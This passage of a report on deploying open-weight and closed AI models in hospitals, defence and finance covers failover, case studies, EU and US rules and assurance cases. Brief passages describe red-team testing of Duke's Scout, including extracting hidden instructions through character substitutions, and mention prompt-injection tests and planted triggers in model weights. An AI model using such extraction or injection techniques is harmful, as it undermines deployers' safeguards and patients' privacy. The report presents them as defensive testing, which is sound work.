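of the time. Downtime rises to about nine hours a year, nearly all of it because of the gateway. If the hospital's program could contact the standby directly when the gateway didn't respond, downtime would fall to about half an hour.

Failures also tend to share causes. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. If the standby is down for 20% of the time that the closed service is down, the hospital has neither for 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% of the time, which is 20 times the first estimate, even with a perfect gateway. A model on the hospital's own servers should share fewer causes of failure with a remote service, but a power outage in the building could still cut off both.

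A standby also counts toward uptime even if it misses more interactions than the closed model. Suppose two patients a day have a dangerous interaction, and the closed model catches 95% of these while the standby catches 80%. During an outage of a few hours, the difference will rarely affect anyone. But if the vendor withdraws the closed model and the hospital takes six weeks to replace it, the standby would miss about 17 of 84 dangerous interactions, where the closed model would have missed about four, and the hospital's uptime for that period could still be 99%.

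Averaging accuracy over the year would hide most of the problem. With the standby in use for 11.5% of the year, the system would catch

88.5% × 95% + 11.5% × 80% ≈ 93.3%

of dangerous interactions, which looks close to the usual 95%. The hospital should therefore measure each level of service separately and decide in advance how much worse the standby may be before pharmacists have to do more of the checking. They could read the full record of every patient with a long list or failing kidneys while the standby is in use. Discharges would be slower, but the pharmacists would probably catch many of the 13 or so extra mistakes.

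## Deployments in defence, health care and finance

The US military, several large hospitals and many businesses already run AI services at scale, but they publish much less about these services than another deployer would need. None of the accounts below describes an open-weight model and a closed model working together on one task, as the hospital's two models do. Some organisations use only one kind of model, some plan to offer both, and some don't say which kind they use.

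### Three closed models at the Pentagon

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI service for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are closed models. The service does not offer Claude because of Anthropic's dispute with the department.

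War Department personnel can put the same question to all three models and get what Lopez calls "a first, second and third opinion" (*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Comparing their answers helps only when the models make different mistakes, and closed models from different companies often make the same ones.

GenAI.mil has many users, but the exact number is uncertain. James Mazol, a senior official, said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the service, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026). A day after that article, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer, more than 2 million users in one week. Mazol's number was probably out of date, since Fortune had already published it on September 1.

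Most of the work is paperwork. Staff can also build agents without writing code, and they built over 103,000 in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By mid-April they had used them 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 times per agent, so most agents can't have had many users. Popular agents draft reports on lessons learned and "staff estimates" of what an operation would require.

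An agent can carry out several steps unaided, and its builder can share it with a team for immediate use, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to "distrust and verify" what the AI produces, eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* reports. But busy staff may not check closely, and an error in a staff estimate could affect a real operation. Software that won't send a draft until someone approves it is more reliable than telling staff to check.

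Only people with a military identity card can use the service, and only from the department's unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train the company's public or commercial models. The announcement doesn't mention whether OpenAI staff could read prompts. The department has cleared all three models for sensitive unclassified data. This clearance concerns data protection, so a model that gives poor answers could still pass.

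Officials praise the department's testing team, but Breaking Defense reports no test results. If one model fails, a user can open another, though an agent built with Google's tool probably won't run on ChatGPT without changes. In July, Senator Warren, who has criticised the department's use of AI, asked Hegseth how the department chooses a model for a task, how it compares the models' accuracy, and what the contract terms are (Warren, 2026). A hospital board could ask its own engineers the same questions.

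### Open models on closed networks

The department also wants open models for more sensitive work. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had signed both open-source and proprietary suppliers because relying on one partner was "irresponsible", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He described using open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department.

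The announcement included no date for the models' arrival. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and Warren points out that Reflection had not publicly released any model by July. In late September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to classified networks as a plan. The agreements may eventually produce the best-funded mixture of open and closed models anywhere, but so far they mainly show what the department wants.

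NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how Palantir, which sells data software to governments, will adapt NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models for government agencies. An agency can run its model on machines with no connection to outside networks, train it on its own data and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's software controls which data each user and model can access, and records what they do.

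An agency would therefore depend on a proprietary platform even though it owned the model. It could keep a Nemotron model for years, but if it switched platforms, it might have to rebuild every permission and data connection around the model. NVIDIA also promotes continual retraining on the agency's new data as an advantage. Each retrained model would need new tests, and NVIDIA doesn't explain in the announcement who would run them or approve the new version.

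NVIDIA doesn't name any agency that uses the system or give accuracy figures. It also doesn't say what the model may do without approval or what happens when it fails. A related Palantir and Nemotron system for managing supply chains was first deployed inside NVIDIA. Palantir's software has also hosted a closed model, Claude, which was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit when the Pentagon made its May announcement. But neither Nemotron nor Claude is known to have passed work to the other there.

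### A hospital system with a randomised trial

Duke University's health system has published much better evidence. Its Scout platform answers a clinician's question about one patient by searching notes, test results and medication records. Every claim in the answer has a citation that links to the supporting passage or value. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, and the clinician decides what to do with the answer. During the study, Scout kept no memory between tasks.

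Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used the search tool, Scout, to complete 80,465 tasks in 11 months. They estimate costs from Azure OpenAI prices for the models Scout used, so Scout appears to rely on closed models in Microsoft's cloud.

A randomised trial in late 2025 compared work done with and without Scout across seven specialties. Participants took 37.6% less time to finish tasks with Scout. Accuracy was no worse, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand, and the answers were more complete. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none invented, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

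The later deployment study didn't repeat these accuracy tests or measure whether patients did better. Most of its authors work for the Duke institute that built Scout, so a trial at another hospital would be valuable.

Duke's security review is unusually informative because it reports the faults that testers found. Testers tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data during a task about another and failed. Microsoft's monitoring software detected attempts to get around the model's safeguards. But an early version of Scout relied on the main records system to decide who could see which patient's data, without running its own check. Testers also used odd character substitutions to extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than its designers intended. Duke fixed the problems before the wider launch and began copying every prompt and response to a separate logging system.

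The invented hospital would face the same trade-off as Duke between the cost of a search and how much of a patient's history it covers. The median task cost $1.51 when a clinician searched the whole history and $0.13 when the search covered only the last 30 days. Duke replaced the unlimited search with one that covers two years. Shorter searches helped cut the median cost of all tasks from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August. But Scout could now miss a note about a serious bleed three years ago, which matters a great deal to a clinician prescribing warfarin. A hospital that narrows a search to save money should repeat its accuracy tests afterwards.

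### Open weights in Bonn, a router at Stanford

University Hospital Bonn runs open-weight models on its own isolated servers. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes the system as a permanent service for over 10,000 employees, who can use it with patients' data. The hospital has published the code for its setup, so other hospitals can inspect and copy it. Patients' data doesn't need to reach any model vendor, but staff can't use the strongest closed models.

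Stanford's ChatEHR comes closer to the hypothetical hospital's design. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a router with access to various models. Every call passes through a Stanford-hosted gateway that handles permissions, logging and monitoring for all the model providers. A hospital could use this arrangement to send a patient's full record to a local model and a shortened version to a closed one.

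A separate Stanford pilot tested AI on a task much like the discharge check. Eleven doctors received daily emails with draft summaries of their patients' hospital stays. They could ignore the drafts but mostly used them, according to Stanford University (2026). Feedback on 100 drafts found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, as Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports.

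The doctors judged most of the unedited drafts harmless and none likely to cause severe harm. The omission rate is still worrying, and it is probably an underestimate because doctors could report only the omissions they noticed. They also thought they had saved over ten minutes per summary, but the records system's logs showed no large savings. Deployers should therefore measure time directly, as Duke did, rather than rely on users' estimates.

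### Finance

Banks have strong reasons to mix open and closed models, since they handle confidential data and can afford their own servers. NVIDIA argues that open models suit finance because using closed ones might break data-security or privacy laws. This argument is too broad, because some vendors will install closed models on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA names no bank in its announcement that has followed its advice.

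Goldman Sachs is a partial example. According to press reports in 2024, an internal platform gave its staff access to closed models from OpenAI and Google as well as Meta's open-weight Llama. But a list of available models doesn't show which one processes a client's file, what data leaves the bank or who approves the answer. Without those details, an outsider can't compare the bank's controls with Duke's.

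A bank that wanted to publish such an account could start with the kind of engineering detail that the software company Salesforce has released.

### What Salesforce measured

Salesforce runs AI agents for other businesses, for jobs such as customer support. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes more than a year of running them. The service is not mission-critical, since a slow customer support answer rarely harms anyone, but a hospital or bank would face many of the same engineering problems.

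One customer's question can trigger several model calls. An embedding model turns text into numbers that software uses to find documents with the relevant facts. A small classifier identifies what the customer wants, and a larger language model writes the reply. An orchestrator called the Atlas Reasoning Engine runs these models in parallel where it can. A typical reply takes five to eight seconds. Coordinating the calls adds less than a tenth of a second, whereas running the same models one after another used to add 1.5 to 3 seconds.

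The system averaged about 722,000 model calls a day and handled 136 billion tokens in March 2026, or about 6,000 tokens per call. A Scout task at Duke averaged roughly 1.2 million tokens, because searching a medical record requires reading a lot of text. A hospital therefore can't estimate its costs from those of a customer-service system.

Salesforce had rented processors that ran all day whether or not anyone needed them. It moved to a system that adds and removes capacity for each model separately. The first three rows of the table are for ApexGuru, a tool that reviews code with a specialised model of 13 billion parameters.

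| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived, one or two users | 13 to 15 seconds | 7 to 8 seconds |
| The same, with more users at once | About 37 seconds | 10 to 11 seconds |
| Requests handled per minute | 50 to 60 | Over 200 |
| Wait for the first answer after 15 idle minutes, three-model agent | About 180 seconds | About 65 seconds |
| Slowdown when traffic rose tenfold | 3 to 4 times | Up to 1.5 times |

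The 180-second wait happened because the system unloaded idle models to save money. The embedding model took about 30 seconds to load, and the language model, which needed the embedding model's output, then took another 150. Salesforce now starts loading the later models as soon as anyone uses the first. Loading them at the same time would still take 150 seconds, so the drop to 65 seconds must also depend on some models already being loaded. Loading models before people arrived for work on weekday mornings prevented over 90% of these delays in busy hours.

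A hospital could use the same method before its afternoon discharges. It could also keep only the slowest model loaded at all times, which Prasad estimates costs about a fifth as much as keeping them all loaded and removes about 70% of the delay. Keeping a model loaded matters most for the hospital's open-weight standby, which would otherwise take several minutes to start during an outage.

The savings are harder to judge because the figures in Prasad's paper conflict. Prasad reports in the text that ApexGuru's running costs fell by 30% to 40%, but a summary table lists a 5.7-fold reduction, or about 82%. The table also gives ApexGuru's delay as about half a second, compared with seven or eight seconds in the text. The paper doesn't explain either difference, and both may reflect different ways of measuring. The smaller saving is safer to plan with. Prasad also warns that paying per use can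 cost more than dedicated hardware when a model is busy all the time.

When a model fails, software stops calling it and sends the orchestrator an error message it can act on. If the tool that queries a database breaks, for example, the agent tries to answer from text instead. Over 95% of agents stayed available during partial outages, and the system lost less than 0.05% of messages at peak load. If that rate applied to all calls on a day with 1.4 million of them, up to 700 would be lost. A shop could tolerate that loss, but a bank could not lose 700 fraud alerts, so it would need to store each request until some part of the system confirmed that the request had been handled.

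Working around a failed part can also hide a loss of accuracy. If the database fails and the system answers from text instead, the answer may be worse, but the system still counts as available. Salesforce had a similar problem with speed. Every model met its time limit but the combined answer was late, so the company now measures the whole sequence as well as each part.

Prasad doesn't identify which models are open and which are closed. Product teams upload ApexGuru's model to Salesforce's own store, so the company must have its weights. The system also ran into "external API limits", which suggests that some calls go to outside vendors. Filters mask sensitive data and check for abusive language before each call, but the paper gives no figures for what they miss. It also doesn't describe what an agent may do without approval. Agents resolved about a third more support cases without human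 help than bots using a single language model did, but the paper doesn't explain how Salesforce compared them.

### Who controls what

The table compares the systems on the three questions of control. Stanford's discharge summaries are left out because they were a pilot.

| System | Status | Who can see the data | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Daily use | The department; for ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI promises isolation | The vendors, under unpublished terms | Vendors see the weights; users see only answers |
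| Palantir with Nemotron | Announced for agencies | The agency | The agency, which keeps the weights | The agency can examine the model but not all of Palantir's software |
| Scout | Daily use | Duke and, apparently, Microsoft's cloud | The vendor controls the models and Duke the rest | Duke can inspect its own software and logs |
| Bonn's service | Daily use | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital; anyone can read the setup code |
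| Salesforce's agents | Daily use | Salesforce and possibly outside vendors | Salesforce for ApexGuru's model; unclear for others | Salesforce for ApexGuru's model; unclear for others |

Bonn has the most control on all three counts, but Duke has stronger published evidence that its system helps clinicians. A deployer might reasonably prefer a closed model backed by a good trial to an open-weight model that nobody has tested on the same work. The deployer could also run the same trial on an open-weight model to measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose in exchange for the extra control.

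Published results for the safeguards are much patchier than the descriptions of them.

| Safeguard | Where | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping patients' records apart | Scout | Testers could not extract data across patients |
| A citation for every claim | Scout | Nothing invented in 187 claims |
| Review by doctors | Stanford's pilot | Found omissions in 25 of 100 drafts |
| Working around failed models | Salesforce | Over 95% of agents available in partial outages |
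| Masking data before model calls | Salesforce | None in Prasad's study |
| Staff review of drafts | GenAI.mil | None in the accounts above |
| Isolation and audit records | Palantir with Nemotron | None in NVIDIA's announcement |

Scout's citations are the safeguard the hospital could copy most easily. If each drug on Margaret Ellis's list linked to the line in her record where the open-weight model found it, the pharmacist could check the whole list in a minute or two. The links would expose an invented drug or a wrong dose, but not a missing drug, which would have no link. The hospital would therefore still need its separate search of the record for every known medicine.

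## Who is responsible, and how a safety argument is built

Suppose the system leaves warfarin off Margaret Ellis's medication list and she bleeds at home. The hospital built the check, a vendor supplied the closed model, and a developer published the open-weight one. European and American rules put most of the responsibility on the organisation that turns models into a working system, even if it can't inspect those models. Suppliers mainly owe that organisation information and whatever they promised in the contract.

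| Rules | Who has the duty | What they must do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, probably the hospital | Control the risks and meet the Act's requirements before use | Technical documentation, test results, logs and a formal assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Tell builders what the model can and can't do | Up-to-date documentation |
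| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Keep their technology secure and running, including services they buy | A register of contracts, required contract terms, tests and exit plans |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks, though regulators can't enforce it and it excludes generative AI | Check models before use and monitor them afterwards | Validation and monitoring results |
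| US medical software rules | The software's maker | Meet four criteria or follow the rules for medical devices | A purpose and display that fit the criteria, or the evidence required for a device |

### Becoming a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the heaviest duties to a high-risk system's provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that only uses a finished product has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained staff to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

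An organisation can also become the provider of a system someone else made. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The hospital turned a general-purpose model into a medication check, so it would be the provider if that check is high-risk. The check is probably high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. EU device law has separate rules for devices that a hospital makes only for its own patients, so the hospital should get legal advice before deciding whether the check is high-risk.

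When a customer becomes the provider in this way, the original provider has to cooperate. Under amendments made in July 2026, that can include providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would tell the hospital much that it can't learn by querying the model. But the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties and no right under this rule to the original provider's help, so the hospital should check for such a sentence before its engineers write any code.

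Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. For example, the hospital might reach the closed model through a cloud company and need to know whether that company or the model's developer will answer its questions.

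### Open components and general-purpose models

People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need to sign such an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* instead encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short descriptions of a model or its data. An open-source gateway such as LiteLLM would probably be exempt, although a malicious release could expose the hospital's passwords.

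The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the hospital would apparently need a written agreement for its open-weight model too. That may be hard to get, because a developer who releases a model for anyone to download may not respond to a hospital's request. The hospital could choose a developer willing to sign. It could also pay a company that supports the model, after asking a lawyer whether that company's signature is enough.

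Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 53 to inform anyone who plans to build on those models. Since August 2025, they have had to describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare this documentation if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and it may not cover open-weight models whose licences restrict commercial use.

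None of this documentation would tell the hospital how often a model misses a dangerous drug combination.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess products weren't ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The change took effect on July 27, 2026.

The Act's rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The National Law Review notes that these uses include credit assessment, so a bank that uses AI to judge loan applicants should prepare for that date. Rules for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives both new dates. Existing laws on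 medical devices and data protection apply in the meantime.

The July law also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which can make a system high-risk. The component's purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature meant only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts. This gives companies a reason to describe a safety check as a way to save time.

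### Banks in Europe

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to EU financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers technology in general, and a closed model that a bank uses through its vendor's service would normally count as an outside technology service. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, whatever it buys.

For a bank that uses a closed model, the most useful part of DORA is the list of contract terms it requires. For services that support a critical or important function, the contract must include performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. It must also let the bank and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. A bank can't lawfully use a vendor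 for such a function if the vendor refuses these terms, so the bank has a stronger negotiating position than the hospital.

If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it has no supplier to audit and has to manage the model under its own rules for testing, security and recovery. If it runs the model on a server rented from a cloud company, the contract rules apply to that company.

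### Banks in the United States

American regulators rewrote their main guidance on banks' models in April 2026, but a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such AI.

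The exclusion is unfortunate because the guidance has sensible advice on models whose vendors withhold the code and data. Banks should still learn how such a model works, have someone validate it and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

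On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers everyday uses such as customer service and fraud detection. It advises examiners to consider how much harm a failure could do before considering how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

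As evidence, a bank could give an examiner a record of what each system is allowed to do, the name of the person accountable for it, test results and a plan for shutting it down. The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but a bank would be wise to prepare for examiners' likely questions. State examiners have a similar guide. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

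Regulators also want to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers. Their September proposal would drop the guidance's lists of factors to consider in contracts and give more weight to a bank's own judgment, so American banks would have less official help in deciding what to demand from suppliers. Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking work on their behalf, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

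### Medical software in the United States

A 2016 law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted again in January 2026:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
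- It supports a health professional's decision instead of making it.
- It shows the basis for its advice, so the professional can review it independently.

The hospital's check could meet all four, because it reads text and a pharmacist makes the decision. Showing the basis for the advice is the hardest part with a closed model, since the explanation it writes may not be the real reason for its warning. The hospital should therefore show the relevant facts from the record beside a published reference on the interaction, so that the pharmacist can judge the warning without relying on the model's explanation.

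Under its new guidance, the FDA is more relaxed about software that offers only one recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Margaret Ellis's doctor has several options, including a different antibiotic or a lower warfarin dose with extra blood tests, so the system should list them all.

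If the hospital let the system change doses by itself, or sent its warnings directly to patients, the software would probably count as a device. The hospital, as its maker, would then have to follow the device rules, which can require FDA review before use. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, so hospitals have to work out for themselves how it applies to language models.

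### Contract terms that fill the gaps

Outside EU finance, a deployer often has to negotiate for the information it needs. The hospital should ask for the right to test the model with secret cases and to show the results to regulators. It should also ask for independent auditors' reports on the vendor's security, since a vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them inspect its offices. These reports would not show that the model catches drug interactions.

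The contract should define a "change" broadly enough to include compression, hidden instructions, reasoning effort, content filters and data retention as well as new weights. Otherwise the vendor could alter the answers considerably without having to notify the hospital. Ninety days' notice before a model is retired would give the hospital more than the six weeks it expects to need to replace it. Windsurf got less than five days' notice before Anthropic cut most of its access to Claude.

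An incident clause might give the vendor 24 hours to report a confirmed fault and identify which of the hospital's requests it affected. Pharmacists could then recheck the patients involved. The clause wouldn't help with a fault the vendor hasn't noticed, and none of the three hosts in the Dragos campaign knew it had been breached until Dragos reported it.

Exit help covers less for a closed model than for most software, because the vendor won't hand over the weights. The hospital can ask for copies of its logs and training examples, written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the hospital's data, and continued access to the old version while it tests a replacement. No contract can guarantee that access after a government order bans the model.

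The contract should also list every use the vendor forbids. One hospital may be too small to win all these terms, but a group of hospitals buying together would have a better chance. Even a good contract mostly provides money after something goes wrong, and vendors usually limit how much they will pay.

### An assurance case for the hospital

Before using the system, the hospital's board needs to know why its engineers think it is safe enough. The engineers can explain this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Safety engineers have long written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

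The safety case starts with one top claim. The hospital could claim, "This system is acceptable for checking the medicines of adults going home from the general wards, provided a pharmacist approves every list." The case specifies the exact open-weight file, the dated release of the closed model and the version of the hospital's own code. The claim doesn't cover children or cancer patients, so pharmacists continue to check their medicines by hand.

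The engineers have to define "acceptable" before they see any results. They might require that pharmacists using the system miss no more dangerous drug interactions than pharmacists working without it. To test that, they first have to measure how many interactions the pharmacists miss now.

They then divide the top claim into smaller claims they can test. The last column of the table lists findings that would prove each of them wrong.

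| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: no name, address or free text reaches the vendor | The form's code, a log of everything sent, and testers' failed attempts to get a name through | A single name in the log |
| Actions: the system can't change a prescription or send a list without approval | Account permissions, refused calls in the log, and tests with hidden instructions | One unapproved change or email |
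| Accuracy: the check flags at least 90% of dangerous interactions, including in high-risk patients | Secret test cases with answers the pharmacists agreed on, and random reviews of real lists | A result below 90% in either group |
| Continuity: checks continue if the closed model disappears | Test results for the standby, and an afternoon's drill with the closed model switched off | Unchecked patients going home, or a standby below its own accuracy target |

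The system could be unsafe even if all four sub-claims are true, because a busy pharmacist might approve lists without reading them. People often accept a computer's suggestions too readily, which is called automation bias. The hospital therefore needs a fifth sub-claim, that pharmacists notice the system's mistakes. It could test this by planting errors in practice lists and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

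Small tests support only modest claims. Suppose the system flags 285 of 300 dangerous interactions in the test set, or 95%. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 92%, which supports a claim of 90%. If only 40 of those cases involve patients with long medication lists or failing kidneys, and the system flags 38, the rate is again 95%. But with so few cases, the hospital can be confident only that the true rate is at least about 85%. It must then test the system on more of these patients, lower its claim for them or have a pharmacist read their full records.

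### Claims that depend on the vendor's word

Some of the claims the hospital wants to make in its safety case are supported only by a promise. The engineers can often replace such a claim with a narrower one that they can check, or add a safeguard that works even if the promise is false.

| What the vendor or developer promises | A narrower claim the hospital can check | A safeguard outside the model |
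|---|---|---|
| The vendor doesn't store patients' lists | The lists contain no names, addresses or free text | The hospital's code rejects anything that doesn't fit the form |
| The service runs the version the hospital approved | This week's answers to secret cases were as good as those at approval | Interaction tables also check every list |
| The vendor will give 90 days' notice before retiring the model | The hospital can work for six weeks without it at a stated accuracy | A tested standby on the hospital's servers |
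| The open-weight model has no planted trigger | This exact file found an agreed share of the drugs in test records | Ordinary code searches each record for the name of every known medicine |

Even if the narrower claims hold, the vendor could still store a list that reveals a patient's dementia. The hospital can accept that risk and record it in the safety case, leave out more details, or wait until the vendor offers sealed hardware that the hospital can verify.

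The interaction tables cover only pairs of drugs, so for larger combinations the hospital can rely only on its tests and the pharmacists. It could narrow the top claim to patients on fewer than five drugs, but that would exclude many of the people the check was meant to help.

### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

The best-known objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

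In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed serious fire hazards that a careful safety case should have found.

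Supporters of assurance cases accept this danger but say a good case includes the arguments against it. The hospital could pay someone outside the project to challenge each claim, and publish the objections beside the answers. A reviewer asked to get warfarin dropped from a list unnoticed might try putting it in a scanned letter. Ordinary code can't search an image for drug names, so the safeguard would miss the error if the model misread the scan. The engineers could fix this by sending every page without searchable text to a pharmacist.

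The reviewer must also be able to stop the project. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls this kind of review "effective challenge" and says it needs expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. A junior engineer who reports to the project's manager has little independence or standing. Hospitals could review each other's safety cases, though they might be lenient with a partner that will soon review theirs.

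### Evidence that goes out of date

An assurance case describes a system at one moment, but a closed model can change overnight. The usual solution is to keep the case up to date and give each piece of evidence a version, a date and an expiry condition. A new closed model would invalidate the accuracy results but not the evidence that the form contains no names. A new form would invalidate both, because it would change the information the closed model receives.

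If the vendor changes the model four times a year and the hospital needs two weeks to test each version, the accuracy evidence is out of date for eight weeks a year. A pinned version lets the hospital finish testing before it switches. If the vendor doesn't allow pinning, pharmacists have to check high-risk patients by hand during those weeks.

Unannounced changes are harder to handle. If the hospital tests monthly, about two weeks would pass on average before it had a chance to detect one. The hospital can state in its safety case how large a drop in performance its tests would catch and how quickly. The board then has to decide whether it can accept the harm a smaller drop might do.

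### Numbers that look too certain

Some engineers try to calculate how confident they are in the whole case. If the hospital were 95% confident in each of its five sub-claims, and doubts about them were unrelated, it would be

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

confident that all five were true. But someone has to choose the 95%, and the doubts probably are related, since the same engineers designed the system and most of the tests. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for such calculations in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. A board would learn more from a list of the weakest claims and the evidence that is missing.

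Researchers have little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents, partly because serious accidents are rare and organisations that write careful cases may be more careful in other ways. Writing one also takes weeks of expert time that the hospital could use for testing. The best argument for writing one is that the hospital has to make these decisions anyway, and the board can see from a written case which claims depend on tests and which depend only on a supplier's promise. The case should also name the person who can switch the system off if one of those claims turns out to be false.
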